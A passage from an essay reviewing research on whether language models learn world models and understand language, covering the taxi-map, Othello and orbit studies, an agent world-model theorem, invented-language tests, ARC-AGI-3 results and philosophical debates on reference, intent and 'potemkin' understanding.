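The last row is harder to interpret. This network failed the compression test half the time and its map was a mess, yet it coped with almost any number of detours. It had seen many kinds of odd routes in training, so detours were much less unfamiliar to it. Its size doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained on routes with traffic was just as large. Someone could conclude that a network learns a usable map if its training routes are varied enough, and someone else could reply that a network with a real map wouldn't have needed to see so many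 odd routes. They agree about every number in the tables, and they could test their remaining disagreement by gradually changing how varied the training routes are.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, kept the shortest paths but changed the training method. They trained their best network to predict eight turns ahead, with an extra penalty for predictions that skipped the steps in between. Compression precision rose slightly, from 0.108 to 0.143, as did the share of valid routes with 1 per cent detours, from 69.2 to 73.3 per cent. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

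Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between kinds of training data in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and played nearly perfect games despite detours. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed immediately when detours were introduced. So the network that gave the best results under Ben's definition also did well under Carla's, at least on these tests.

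They also ran the tests on language models from 2024 and earlier, with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the full seating arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression precision was only 0.21. Newer models may do much better, but the result again shows that a model can score perfectly on the usual task and still do badly on these tests.

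### Orbits without Newton

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's law of gravitation also explained their orbits and applied to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict planetary positions would learn any of Newton's mechanics.

They trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Then they gave it a new task with only a few examples. The idea is that a few examples never determine the answer to every other case, so the way a learner fills in the rest reveals what it takes for granted. Statisticians call this its inductive bias. A physicist who saw a few values of the force on a planet would fill in the rest with Newton's law:

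F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained the network further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time they applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

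Missing information does not seem to explain the network's failure. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the mass from the positions alone. But the researchers had included two true values of the force from each test system in the training data, and within a system only the distance changes. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula they found was still wrong.

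A more serious objection is that Kepler would have failed this test too, since he had no law of force, yet it would be odd to say he had no model of the solar system. On Andreas's scale, the network is at least an orrery, and the test is for a simulator. Whether an orrery counts as a world model depends on how we use the term, but it is still a question of fact whether a network that predicts orbits will get forces right after a few examples, and this one didn't.

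The same study includes a game much like the one in the corridor, with a counter on a line of up to five squares. The networks' preferred moves were always legal. But when the researchers trained them further on a few random labels for the squares, the networks often gave different labels to histories that ended on the same square. This happened more often when there were more squares. In Othello, the networks tended to confuse boards that had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to work out the next move, which is all their training had rewarded.

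The networks had still learned a good deal about the board that helped with a new task, though they hadn't learned the whole board. When the researchers trained one to identify whether a board had more black or white discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4 per cent if it hadn't.

They also ran a small trial with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the results were poor. The models had been trained on plenty of physics, and presumably any of them could have written out Newton's law on request. If so, they had learned the law but failed to recognize where it applied, though Marcus would count either failing against them.

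### A theorem about agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. It proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however the agent is built and trained.

By a world model they mean a set of probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), that the environment will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. This is the reinforcement-learning sense of the term, so a record of the present Othello board wouldn't be enough. The proof makes these assumptions:

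1. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
2. Every state can lead to every other by some sequence of actions, at least two actions are available, and the probabilities never change.
3. The agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n steps in order, including goals of the form "do this or that".
4. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

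From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to give the agent goals that can be met in either of two ways and see which way it chooses. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door, and the agent can aim for the door to open either at least seven times in ten presses or fewer than seven. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. Repeating the test with other numbers in place of seven shows roughly how often the door opens.

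The bound on the error tightens as the agent manages longer goals. For a result with an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent at least 90 per cent as successful as the best (δ = 0.1), the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can manage goals of 51 steps, and 0.01 if it can manage 5,001. With goals of two steps, the bound is 0.75, which is useless. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing follows about an agent that is good only at getting an immediate result.

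The bound is also weakest for rare events, where sceptics expect language models to make most of their mistakes. If something happens once in a thousand tries, an agent that meets the conditions for 51 steps could be wrong by more than six times the true probability.

The theorem doesn't apply to a network that only predicts text, because such a network has no goals in an environment. A language model acting as an agent, such as one that fixes software or books a trip, does pursue goals that take many steps. But it doesn't meet all of the theorem's assumptions, because it sees only part of its environment, which also changes. It may also fail completely at some goals, and even one such failure makes δ equal to 1, which leaves the bound uninformative.

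Richens and colleagues tested how much this last problem matters, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although their agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers an agent that can't see everything. So the assumptions may prove stricter than necessary.

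The theorem is consistent with the taxi study. It implies that an agent without a good map must fail at some long journeys, and the networks trained on shortest paths did fail once there were detours. The theorem's condition is that the agent succeeds at a wide range of long tasks. People who disagree about language models mostly disagree about whether the models meet that condition, which the proof doesn't settle.

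The theorem also doesn't show how an agent works. Richens and colleagues say that the agent's choices encode the model, but that the agent might not use it to plan. A huge table listing the correct action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner would. Ben could accept the proof and still say that the table has no world model in his sense.

Someone who asks whether a model holds in "unfamiliar cases" could also mean either new goals or new environments. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one about agents that can adapt when the environment itself changes. Those agents must have learned what causes what, and succeeding at new goals in the same environment requires less than that.

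Some engineers don't assume that language models already have adequate world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that general agents must have learned world models, but criticizes research on language agents for focusing almost entirely on choosing actions. It therefore presents a language model trained specifically to predict how an agent's environment will respond.

### Invented languages

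The networks in the taxi and orbit studies were trained on only one kind of data. Language models have learned from such varied text that it is difficult to find a case unfamiliar to them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues did so in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) by inventing languages. They described the rules of each language in English and asked the models to use the language without seeing any examples. The correct answers looked very unlike ordinary text, so a model that relied on which words usually go together would tend to get them wrong.

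They tested five models, counting two settings of Qwen3-32B separately: GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3-70B, Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-32B set to write out its reasoning before it answers. Llama had not been further trained to follow instructions. They collected 50 outputs from each model for each of seven rules.

In the simplest tests, the models wrote a story of about 20 sentences. One prompt asked for ordinary English. Another included a list of rare letter pairs but still asked for ordinary English. A third included the same list and asked the model to write in a new language with those pairs as its building blocks. If the models only repeated what was in the prompt, the second and third prompts would produce about the same number of rare pairs. The next table gives the median percentage of letter pairs in the output that were on the list.

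| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed but not wanted | Pairs are the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| OLMo-2 | 0 | 3.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.03 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The figure for Qwen3 with reasoning is low because its output includes the reasoning, which is in English. Without the reasoning, the figure is 62.9. Every model except Llama clearly distinguished between seeing the pairs and having to use them.

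Other rules told the models to add an irrelevant verb after each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". All five models did this at least some of the time. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first, the two verbs were less similar in meaning in every model, but the models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

The two hardest rules required translations and had answer keys. One combined about 15 requirements, including word order, tense and family relationships. All five models came closer to its key than random strings did. The other had about 17 requirements, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt, so "two" became "2", for example. On this rule, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median similarity to the key of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes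 matched the answer keys exactly.

The models probably did not memorize the answers. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, and it appeared in unrelated contexts.

They conclude that the results refute the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", the claim that word co-occurrence, surface grammar and similar patterns can explain everything a language model does. Some successes are enough to refute that claim, and they found some. It is very hard to see how counting which words go together could produce an exact translation into a language that nobody had used before.

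Zimmerman and colleagues say they are testing a claim that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrots" to imply, not the phrase itself. They have met people, including academics, who hold something like that claim. Bender's own argument is about meaning, and she could say that following the rules of an invented language is still manipulating form. Most models collapsed on the hardest rule, as Marcus would have predicted. Zimmerman and colleagues title one section "LLMs are not stochastic parrots, but they can act like them".

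The study refutes one of the claims Manheim distinguished, that language models only store how often tokens follow one another. Whether it refutes any broader claim depends on what "superficial" means. Zimmerman and colleagues see no clear boundary between superficial and abstract patterns, and they admit that if patterns of any kind are allowed, everything in their results is pattern matching. Two people could accept all the outputs and still disagree about whether to call them pattern matching.

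These models were also well behind the best of 2026, so the study doesn't show whether newer ones would still struggle with the hardest rule.

### Games that nobody has explained

For current models, the best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments designed to be unfamiliar. People can solve all of them. In the April 2026 revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, 0.50 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

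The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the input it receives at each step. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models, and treats the resulting 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9 per cent came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results date from the same day, so progress over time doesn't explain the difference.

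Anyone who predicted in the spring that such systems would keep failing in unfamiliar environments was wrong about this test within six months. That is strong evidence against the general claim that they can't cope with anything new. But if the same model solves far more with better software for keeping track of what has happened, part of what Carla is looking for may belong to the model and the software together.

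The scores also don't show how a system succeeded. It might have worked out the rules of each environment and planned with them, tried things until something worked, or recognized a puzzle as similar to ones it was trained on. These methods would lead to different results if someone changed a rule halfway through a game. To find out whether a model represents the rules, researchers would need probes and interventions.

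### The question that survives every definition

Does success in familiar cases predict success in unfamiliar ones, how far, and in which domains? Carla needs the answer to decide whether a network has a world model, because she requires a world model to hold in unfamiliar cases. She also has to say how unfamiliar the cases must be and how often the system must be right. Ann and Ben can decide whether a network has a world model in their senses without the answer, but all three need it before they rely on a system for something new.

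A prediction that language models will or won't generalize means very little unless it specifies what differs from training, because these studies have tested several kinds of unfamiliar cases. The taxi networks handled new pairs of start and destination, but two of the three failed when someone forced them off their route. The orbit network handled new solar systems but failed on a new question about them. Qwen3 could often express familiar relationships in strange symbols, which OLMo-2 couldn't.

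Once the change is specified, the two sides should make different predictions. Suppose researchers choose two sets of questions that people find equally hard, one familiar from the training text and one not. If Marcus is right, language models will do much worse on the unfamiliar set, the gap will widen as the questions get less familiar, and it will persist even in models that are nearly perfect on the familiar set. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that language models don't simply use shallow heuristics, the gap should be modest in many domains. I would also expect it to shrink as models improve, and mistakes to depend more on how hard a question is than on how unfamiliar it is.

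Bender and Koller predicted failure only for systems trained on form alone, so a chatbot trained partly on images couldn't test their prediction.

To settle the dispute in one domain, the two sides would have to agree on the details of a test beforehand. They could change some rules of a game like chess after the model's training has ended, then ask about positions under both sets of rules. They would have to decide whether the model may run other programs, use the same harness throughout, and write down the scores they expect. Suppose people get 95 per cent of both sets of questions right and the model gets 98 per cent of the ordinary ones right. A model score of 60 per cent on the altered questions would then support Marcus's position on chess, while 94 per cent would support his opponents'.

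They would then have to repeat this for street maps, physics, medicine and whatever else people want to use the systems for, since the gap may differ between them. In small networks, researchers can also control the training data and test how much variety it takes to close the gap. The taxi networks suggest that it can take a lot, since the one that coped with detours had trained on 91 million random walks through a borough with fewer than 5,000 intersections.

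## What is still disputed about understanding and meaning

Suppose that Bender, Marcus, and Goldstein and Levinstein all agree on what a particular chatbot encodes, which of that information it uses, and how often it is right in unfamiliar cases. Then someone asks whether the chatbot understands what it writes. Under the method of elimination, they must answer without using "understand" or near-synonyms such as "grasp" and "comprehend".

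*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) proposes asking instead which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform. But they already agree about most of that, and they could still disagree about:

- whether the chatbot's words refer to things in the world
- whether it has communicative intent
- whether anyone can hold it to what it says
- whether its explanations predict what it can do

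Experiments can settle most of the question about explanations, but they can't do as much for the others.

### Do its words refer to anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's words refer to anything. If ants crossing the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they haven't said anything. But if Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message, he has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this. The question is whether a language model's words are more like the ants' trail or Luke's message.

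Suppose Luke's only information about Peano comes from a short article consisting of that one false sentence. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Since it is false, something else must connect the name to Peano. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the connection is historical. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This view is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

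Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "That's a beech", they are wrong, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. It refers to whatever tree the experts use it for.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models as follows:

1. A word refers to something because of the history of its use in a speech community. A speaker needs no experience of the thing and hardly any true beliefs about it.
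2. People with such histories behind their words wrote the text that language models learn from.
3. So if a language model belongs to the speech community in the relevant way, its words refer too.

They don't claim that their argument is decisive, and its main difficulty is the "if" in the last step. As evidence that models belong, they point out that models use language in apparently ordinary ways. They compare a model with Izzy, an imaginary person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to chat normally and wrote something about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he had referred to Peano. But Izzy is a person, and someone who thinks his words refer because he is a person won't find the comparison persuasive.

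Another difficulty is that reference may require an intention. Luke surely doesn't need to think about speech communities, but he may need some implicit intention to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have such an intention. They also address only whether a model's *words* refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

Even if they are right, reference is easy. Luke refers to Peano even though his only belief about him is false. A chatbot could therefore refer to Peano and be wrong about everything he did, so showing that its words refer wouldn't show that it had a world model in any of the three senses.

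### Three replies to the octopus

Bender and Koller's octopus argument has three premises: meaning connects language to something outside it, a language model receives only form, and form doesn't carry enough information to learn the connection.

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that form alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. But they deny that a model's inputs are only form, since they are strings that people have used to refer to things. By their account, the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though he couldn't recognize one. They note, however, that Bender and Koller asked a different question, whether a system could *learn* a broader relation of meaning. The octopus has no access to the word's history, and that history wouldn't help him with the catapult. So the argument about learning survives, and Mandelkern and Linzen block only the further inference that his words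 refer to nothing.

Piantadosi and Hill reject the opening premise. On their view, as Millière and Buckner report it, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Justice" has no clear referent in the world and "perpetual motion machine" has none, yet both are meaningful. People use the relations between concepts when they write, so text is rich evidence about them. An octopus that worked out how "coconut" relates to "palm", "shell" and "eat" would have learned at least part of the word's meaning.

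Explaining meaning through relations between concepts avoids the problem of connecting words to the world, but Millière and Buckner describe several difficulties. If the whole network of concepts determines each meaning, changing one belief could change the meaning of every word. It is also hard to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from relations between words. And Ned Block, who developed the theory that Piantadosi and Hill draw on, included a concept's links to perception and action in its role, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense.

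Mollo and Millière accept that representing the world requires a connection to it, but they think training can supply one. On their account, an internal state represents something only if a process of selection has given it the function of carrying information about that thing. Having a function means the state can be wrong, just as a heart can malfunction. Predicting the next token seems to select only for getting the text right, but developers then train chatbots on human preferences, and people prefer factually accurate answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this further training can select internal states for representing the world correctly. They therefore reject the premise that the system receives only form, at least for chatbots trained this way.

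Bender concedes that training on images might give a model a very thin kind of understanding, but on Mollo and Millière's account, neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model to represent things in the world. A text-only chatbot with the right further training could represent coconuts, while a model trained on captioned photographs might not. However, raters who can't verify an answer may reward one that merely sounds right, and training would then select for states that track what raters believe rather than states that track the world. Which kind of state a particular training process selected for is a factual question, though a difficult one.

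Whether the right history is enough for a word to refer is mostly a question for the theory of reference. Two people could know every weight in a network and who wrote every training text, and still disagree about this. Separating two senses of "refer" with subscripts would remove some of the disagreement. Let refer₁ mean having the right history, and refer₂ mean having the right history and an intention to continue it. A chatbot's "Peano" might refer₁ without referring₂. Philosophers could still disagree about which relation explains why Luke's message is false, but that is a question about human language that they were debating long before chatbots existed.

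### Does it mean to tell anyone anything?

Several philosophers have tried to explain reference without the intention it seems to require. Millière and Buckner report that Koch thinks a model's design can take the place of intention, because engineers build the model to continue the patterns in its training data. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough for a word to keep its reference. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to libraries, whose books have meaning because people wrote them.

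The library comparison has difficulty explaining how a model can introduce a new name. A chatbot can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and give its parts names that no earlier use connects to them. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a model has intentions if the most manageable way to explain its behaviour is to attribute intentions to it.

Bender's claim is about communicative intent, and a system could continue the use of a name correctly without any purpose in writing it. Some philosophers call chatbots' false output "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard to truth. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* points out that even this term may credit chatbots with too much, because a person who bullshits is usually trying to achieve something.

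If the parties ban the word "intent" as well, part of this dispute becomes a factual question about whether the chatbot represents the effect a reply will have on its reader and chooses the reply because of that effect. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to write a message that will get his flatmate to open a window. Researchers could look for a state in the chatbot that represents whether the flatmate will comply, then alter it and see whether the chatbot rewrites the message. If it did, that would show that a predicted effect on a reader guides the chatbot's words.

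Bender could accept this result and say that a thermostat also acts to bring about a temperature. She would then have to say what is missing. If she thinks that only a conscious being can mean something, the dispute is about consciousness. If she thinks that the goal must be the system's own, she and her opponents can ask where its goals came from and whether they persist from one conversation to the next. But if they agree about all this and still argue over whether to call the state an intent, they seem to disagree only about the word.

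### Can anyone hold it to what it says?

A concept can be applied wrongly. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described the bridge as its own body. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* discusses the view that using a concept requires only that other people can judge whether one has used it correctly. Language models plausibly meet that condition, since people correct them during and after training.

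A person who asserts something normally has to give reasons for it if challenged, withdraw it if it turns out to be false, and perhaps compensate someone who relied on it. A speaking clock can give the wrong time, but nobody thinks it has these obligations. Researchers can measure some relevant facts about chatbots, such as whether a chatbot gives the same answer when they rephrase the question, and whether it changes its answer because of good evidence or merely because the user insists.

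Those facts don't determine who is responsible. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a passenger a refund that the airline doesn't offer. The passenger and the airline may agree on how the chatbot works and what it wrote, but disagree about whether the airline has to pay. That is a disagreement about norms. They could argue about it without mentioning understanding, and the outcome would matter to both of them. A more consistent chatbot might make it more reasonable for the passenger to rely on the promise, but a probe couldn't show that the promise is binding.

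### Explaining a concept and using it

People who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognize one, and most of them can write one. Examiners rely on this kind of connection between explaining a concept and using it, since they can ask only a few questions about each subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* whether the connection also holds for language models.

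They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. So there are small sets of questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call keystones, that only a person with the correct interpretation would get entirely right. If S is such a set, a model has "potemkin understanding" when

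f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

The model passes the test that would be good evidence of understanding in a person, but it has the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with no houses behind them. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

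They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define the concept, judge whether examples were instances of it, produce an instance under some constraint, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The next table gives the percentage of errors on the other tasks when the model had defined the concept correctly. (Mancoridis and colleagues double the figures for judging examples, so that guessing would score 100. The table reverses this, so guessing would score 50.)

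| Model | Errors judging examples (%) | Errors producing an instance (%) | Errors editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

These are poor results for systems that define the concepts almost perfectly. But the term "potemkin" is a little strong, because the models used the concepts correctly more than half the time.

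Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge what they had produced. The judgement contradicted the original answer 32 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and about 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was only 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, so this kind of inconsistency isn't a fixed property of language models.

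The main weakness of the study is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that nobody who understood these concepts would fail in these ways, but they checked this only by looking at examples. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and then marked its own answer wrong. Plenty of people who know what a second cousin is would make the same mistake.

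The error rates also don't quite show whether explanations predict performance. Suppose people who define a concept correctly use it correctly 90 per cent of the time, and people who define it wrongly do so 40 per cent of the time. We could then use a person's definition to predict how well they would use the concept. If a model used concepts correctly 60 per cent of the time whether its definitions were right or wrong, its definitions would not help us predict its performance. Testing this requires enough wrong definitions for comparison, but only about 13 of the seven models' 224 definitions were wrong.

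### Gravity on a grid

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) makes a similar comparison for 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity and buoyancy. In the easy task, a model read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name removed and chose the name from four options. GPT-3.5 got 97.3 per cent right and GPT-4 95.0 per cent. Human judges found no factual errors in either model's own descriptions of the concepts.

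In the hard task, the models were given three pairs of coloured grids and had to choose which concept explained the change from the first grid to the second in each pair. For gravity, one pair might show a block high up in the first grid and at the bottom in the second. Some models received the grids as tables of numbers and others as images. The "core" grids were drawn for the study, while the "associative" ones came from an existing set of abstract puzzles that reminded people of physical concepts.

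| | Core grids (%) | Associative grids (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3.5, numbers | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4, numbers | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o, images | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1, images | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| o3-mini, numbers | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, numbers | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| People | 89.5 | 77.8 |

GPT-4o correctly described the objects in the grids and how they changed in 86.7 per cent of a sample of 60 pairs, which suggests that the models' failures weren't due to an inability to read the grids. Scores didn't improve when GPT-4 was given worked examples or when two smaller models were trained on more grids.

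The researchers conclude that the models lack deep understanding and that the deficiency is intrinsic. The first conclusion depends on what "deep understanding" means, and the second goes beyond the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 did badly on the core grids because it kept looking for a rule that would predict the second grid exactly, and those grids have no such rule. The researchers themselves think better instructions might help. Recognizing gravity in a few coloured squares also takes a talent for visual analogy, which someone good at physics could lack. The results do show that an excellent verbal description of gravity did not reliably indicate whether these models would recognize a picture of it.

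The study calls this pattern "the stochastic parrot phenomenon", which gives the phrase yet another meaning. Bender's claim is about intent and form, so a model getting every grid right would not affect it.

### Do newer models still have the gap?

Neither study tested a model newer than early 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, another test that uses abstract grids, rose so sharply during 2026 that the old error rates are weak evidence about current models.

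*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) has more recent figures for a different task. It gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's human rights and scored, from 1 to 5, how well each model read the situation and how well it reasoned about what the person could do. Every model did better at reading the situation, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was 28 to 37 per cent for the four weakest models, but only 5 per cent for the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol, which scored 4.41 and 4.17. This suggests the gap shrinks as models improve. But the two tasks may not be equally hard, so the judge's scores can't show whether the remaining gap is larger than a person's would be. The same problem affects *How Far Are We?* (2026), in which models did best at identifying and formulating problems in mathematical modelling and got steadily worse in the later stages.

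A system can also perform well but give a wrong explanation. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) asked AI systems to discover laws in simulated worlds with altered physics. In all five completed trials with an altered law of drag, the system predicted the data well, but it found the right exponent in only one. With altered gravity, it found roughly the right exponent in four trials out of five but made good long-range predictions in only one. The experiment was less than half finished, so these counts show only that either ability can occur without the other.

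A language model's accuracy also depends on how probable the correct answer is. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Someone who can explain the cipher should do about equally well with both. Reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

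Whether a system's explanations predict its performance is a question of fact. It matters to anyone who relies on a chatbot, because people naturally trust an adviser who explains things well. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) credits models with comprehension, in a behavioural sense, when they can explain a principle they can't reliably apply. Mancoridis and colleagues call much the same pattern an illusion of understanding. This difference in description is verbal, since both accept that the explanations are good and the performance is bad.

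### Grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding*, Beckmann and Queloz suggest grading understanding by the mechanism behind it. They distinguish three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the network has a feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
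- **Principled understanding:** it has a compact mechanism that produces many facts, such as the circular method that a small network learned for clock arithmetic.

They don't place language models as a whole on this scale. A single model may have a general method for one task and a memorized answer for another, so the question is which mechanism produces the answer in a given case. Researchers can therefore investigate each grade with probes and interventions.

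The grades work much like subscripts. If a network has a bridge feature that affects its output, it has understanding₁ of the bridge, and Bender could agree without changing her view of anything else. Calling the feature a kind of understanding gives no new reason to expect good directions to the bridge from the network, though the mechanism itself may. For example, a network that has a method for addition should do well on new sums, while one that has memorized the answers shouldn't.

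Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, add that we shouldn't expect one mechanism to be responsible for everything a model does with a concept. They compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors reason well and others badly, and the verdict comes from all the notes together. When a person explains something well, we can usually infer that they will do related things well too. In a language model, explaining a rhyme scheme and writing a rhyme may depend on different mechanisms, and a bad mechanism may override a good one. This would explain the potemkin results without supposing that the model lacks the concept entirely or has it in the way a person does.

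### Reasoning without understanding

Kempt and Lavie, in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, separate reasoning from understanding, which people usually put together. They think language models lack understanding, common sense and grounding, but that some of them really reason. A reasoning model imitates the way a person thinks a problem through aloud. It writes a step, uses that step to produce the next, and sometimes finds and corrects a mistake. If reasoning is the ability to solve problems and produce new information in this way, then a model that imitates it well enough is reasoning. They compare this to knowing how to do something without being able to say why it works.

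They also accept that such reasoning is brittle, partly because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. Taking the written steps at face value is also a problem. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether the steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on steps that make no sense.

Some philosophers define reasoning in a way that rules out Kempt and Lavie's view. Paul Boghossian requires a reasoner to take the premises to justify the conclusion, which a system without beliefs can't do. Kempt and Lavie could agree that no language model reasons in Boghossian's sense, and he could agree that some of them solve problems by writing out steps, so to that extent the dispute is verbal. But whether the written steps produce the answer is a factual question, which researchers can test by altering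 a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Is "understanding" bedrock?

The method of elimination doesn't work for bedrock concepts, because nobody can state a disagreement about them in simpler terms. If understanding is a bedrock concept, Bender and her opponents could agree on everything else and still have a real disagreement that they can't state without the word "understanding".

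Queloz and Beckmann's "reintroduction argument" might seem to support this. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. A score of 95 per cent on a medical test isn't enough, since the model might rely on shortcuts that fail for this patient. Its record on similar patients would be better evidence, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has. So she needs to know how the model reached its answer: whether it responds to the causes of the disease, whether it would still succeed if irrelevant details of the case changed, whether its answers to related questions fit together, and whether it has found an underlying rule. Each of these questions matches some philosopher's account of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to avoid the concept will bring it back under another name, and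 that the question about understanding is not merely verbal.

They are right that the doctor's questions aren't about a word. But the method only requires her to avoid the word "understand" while asking about the same subject, and she has just asked everything she needs to know that way. If the concept were bedrock, she should have been unable to do this. Her questions can also have different answers, as when an AI system found the right law of gravity and still predicted badly. In that case, asking whether it "really" understood gravity seems as empty as asking which kind of freedom is really freedom.

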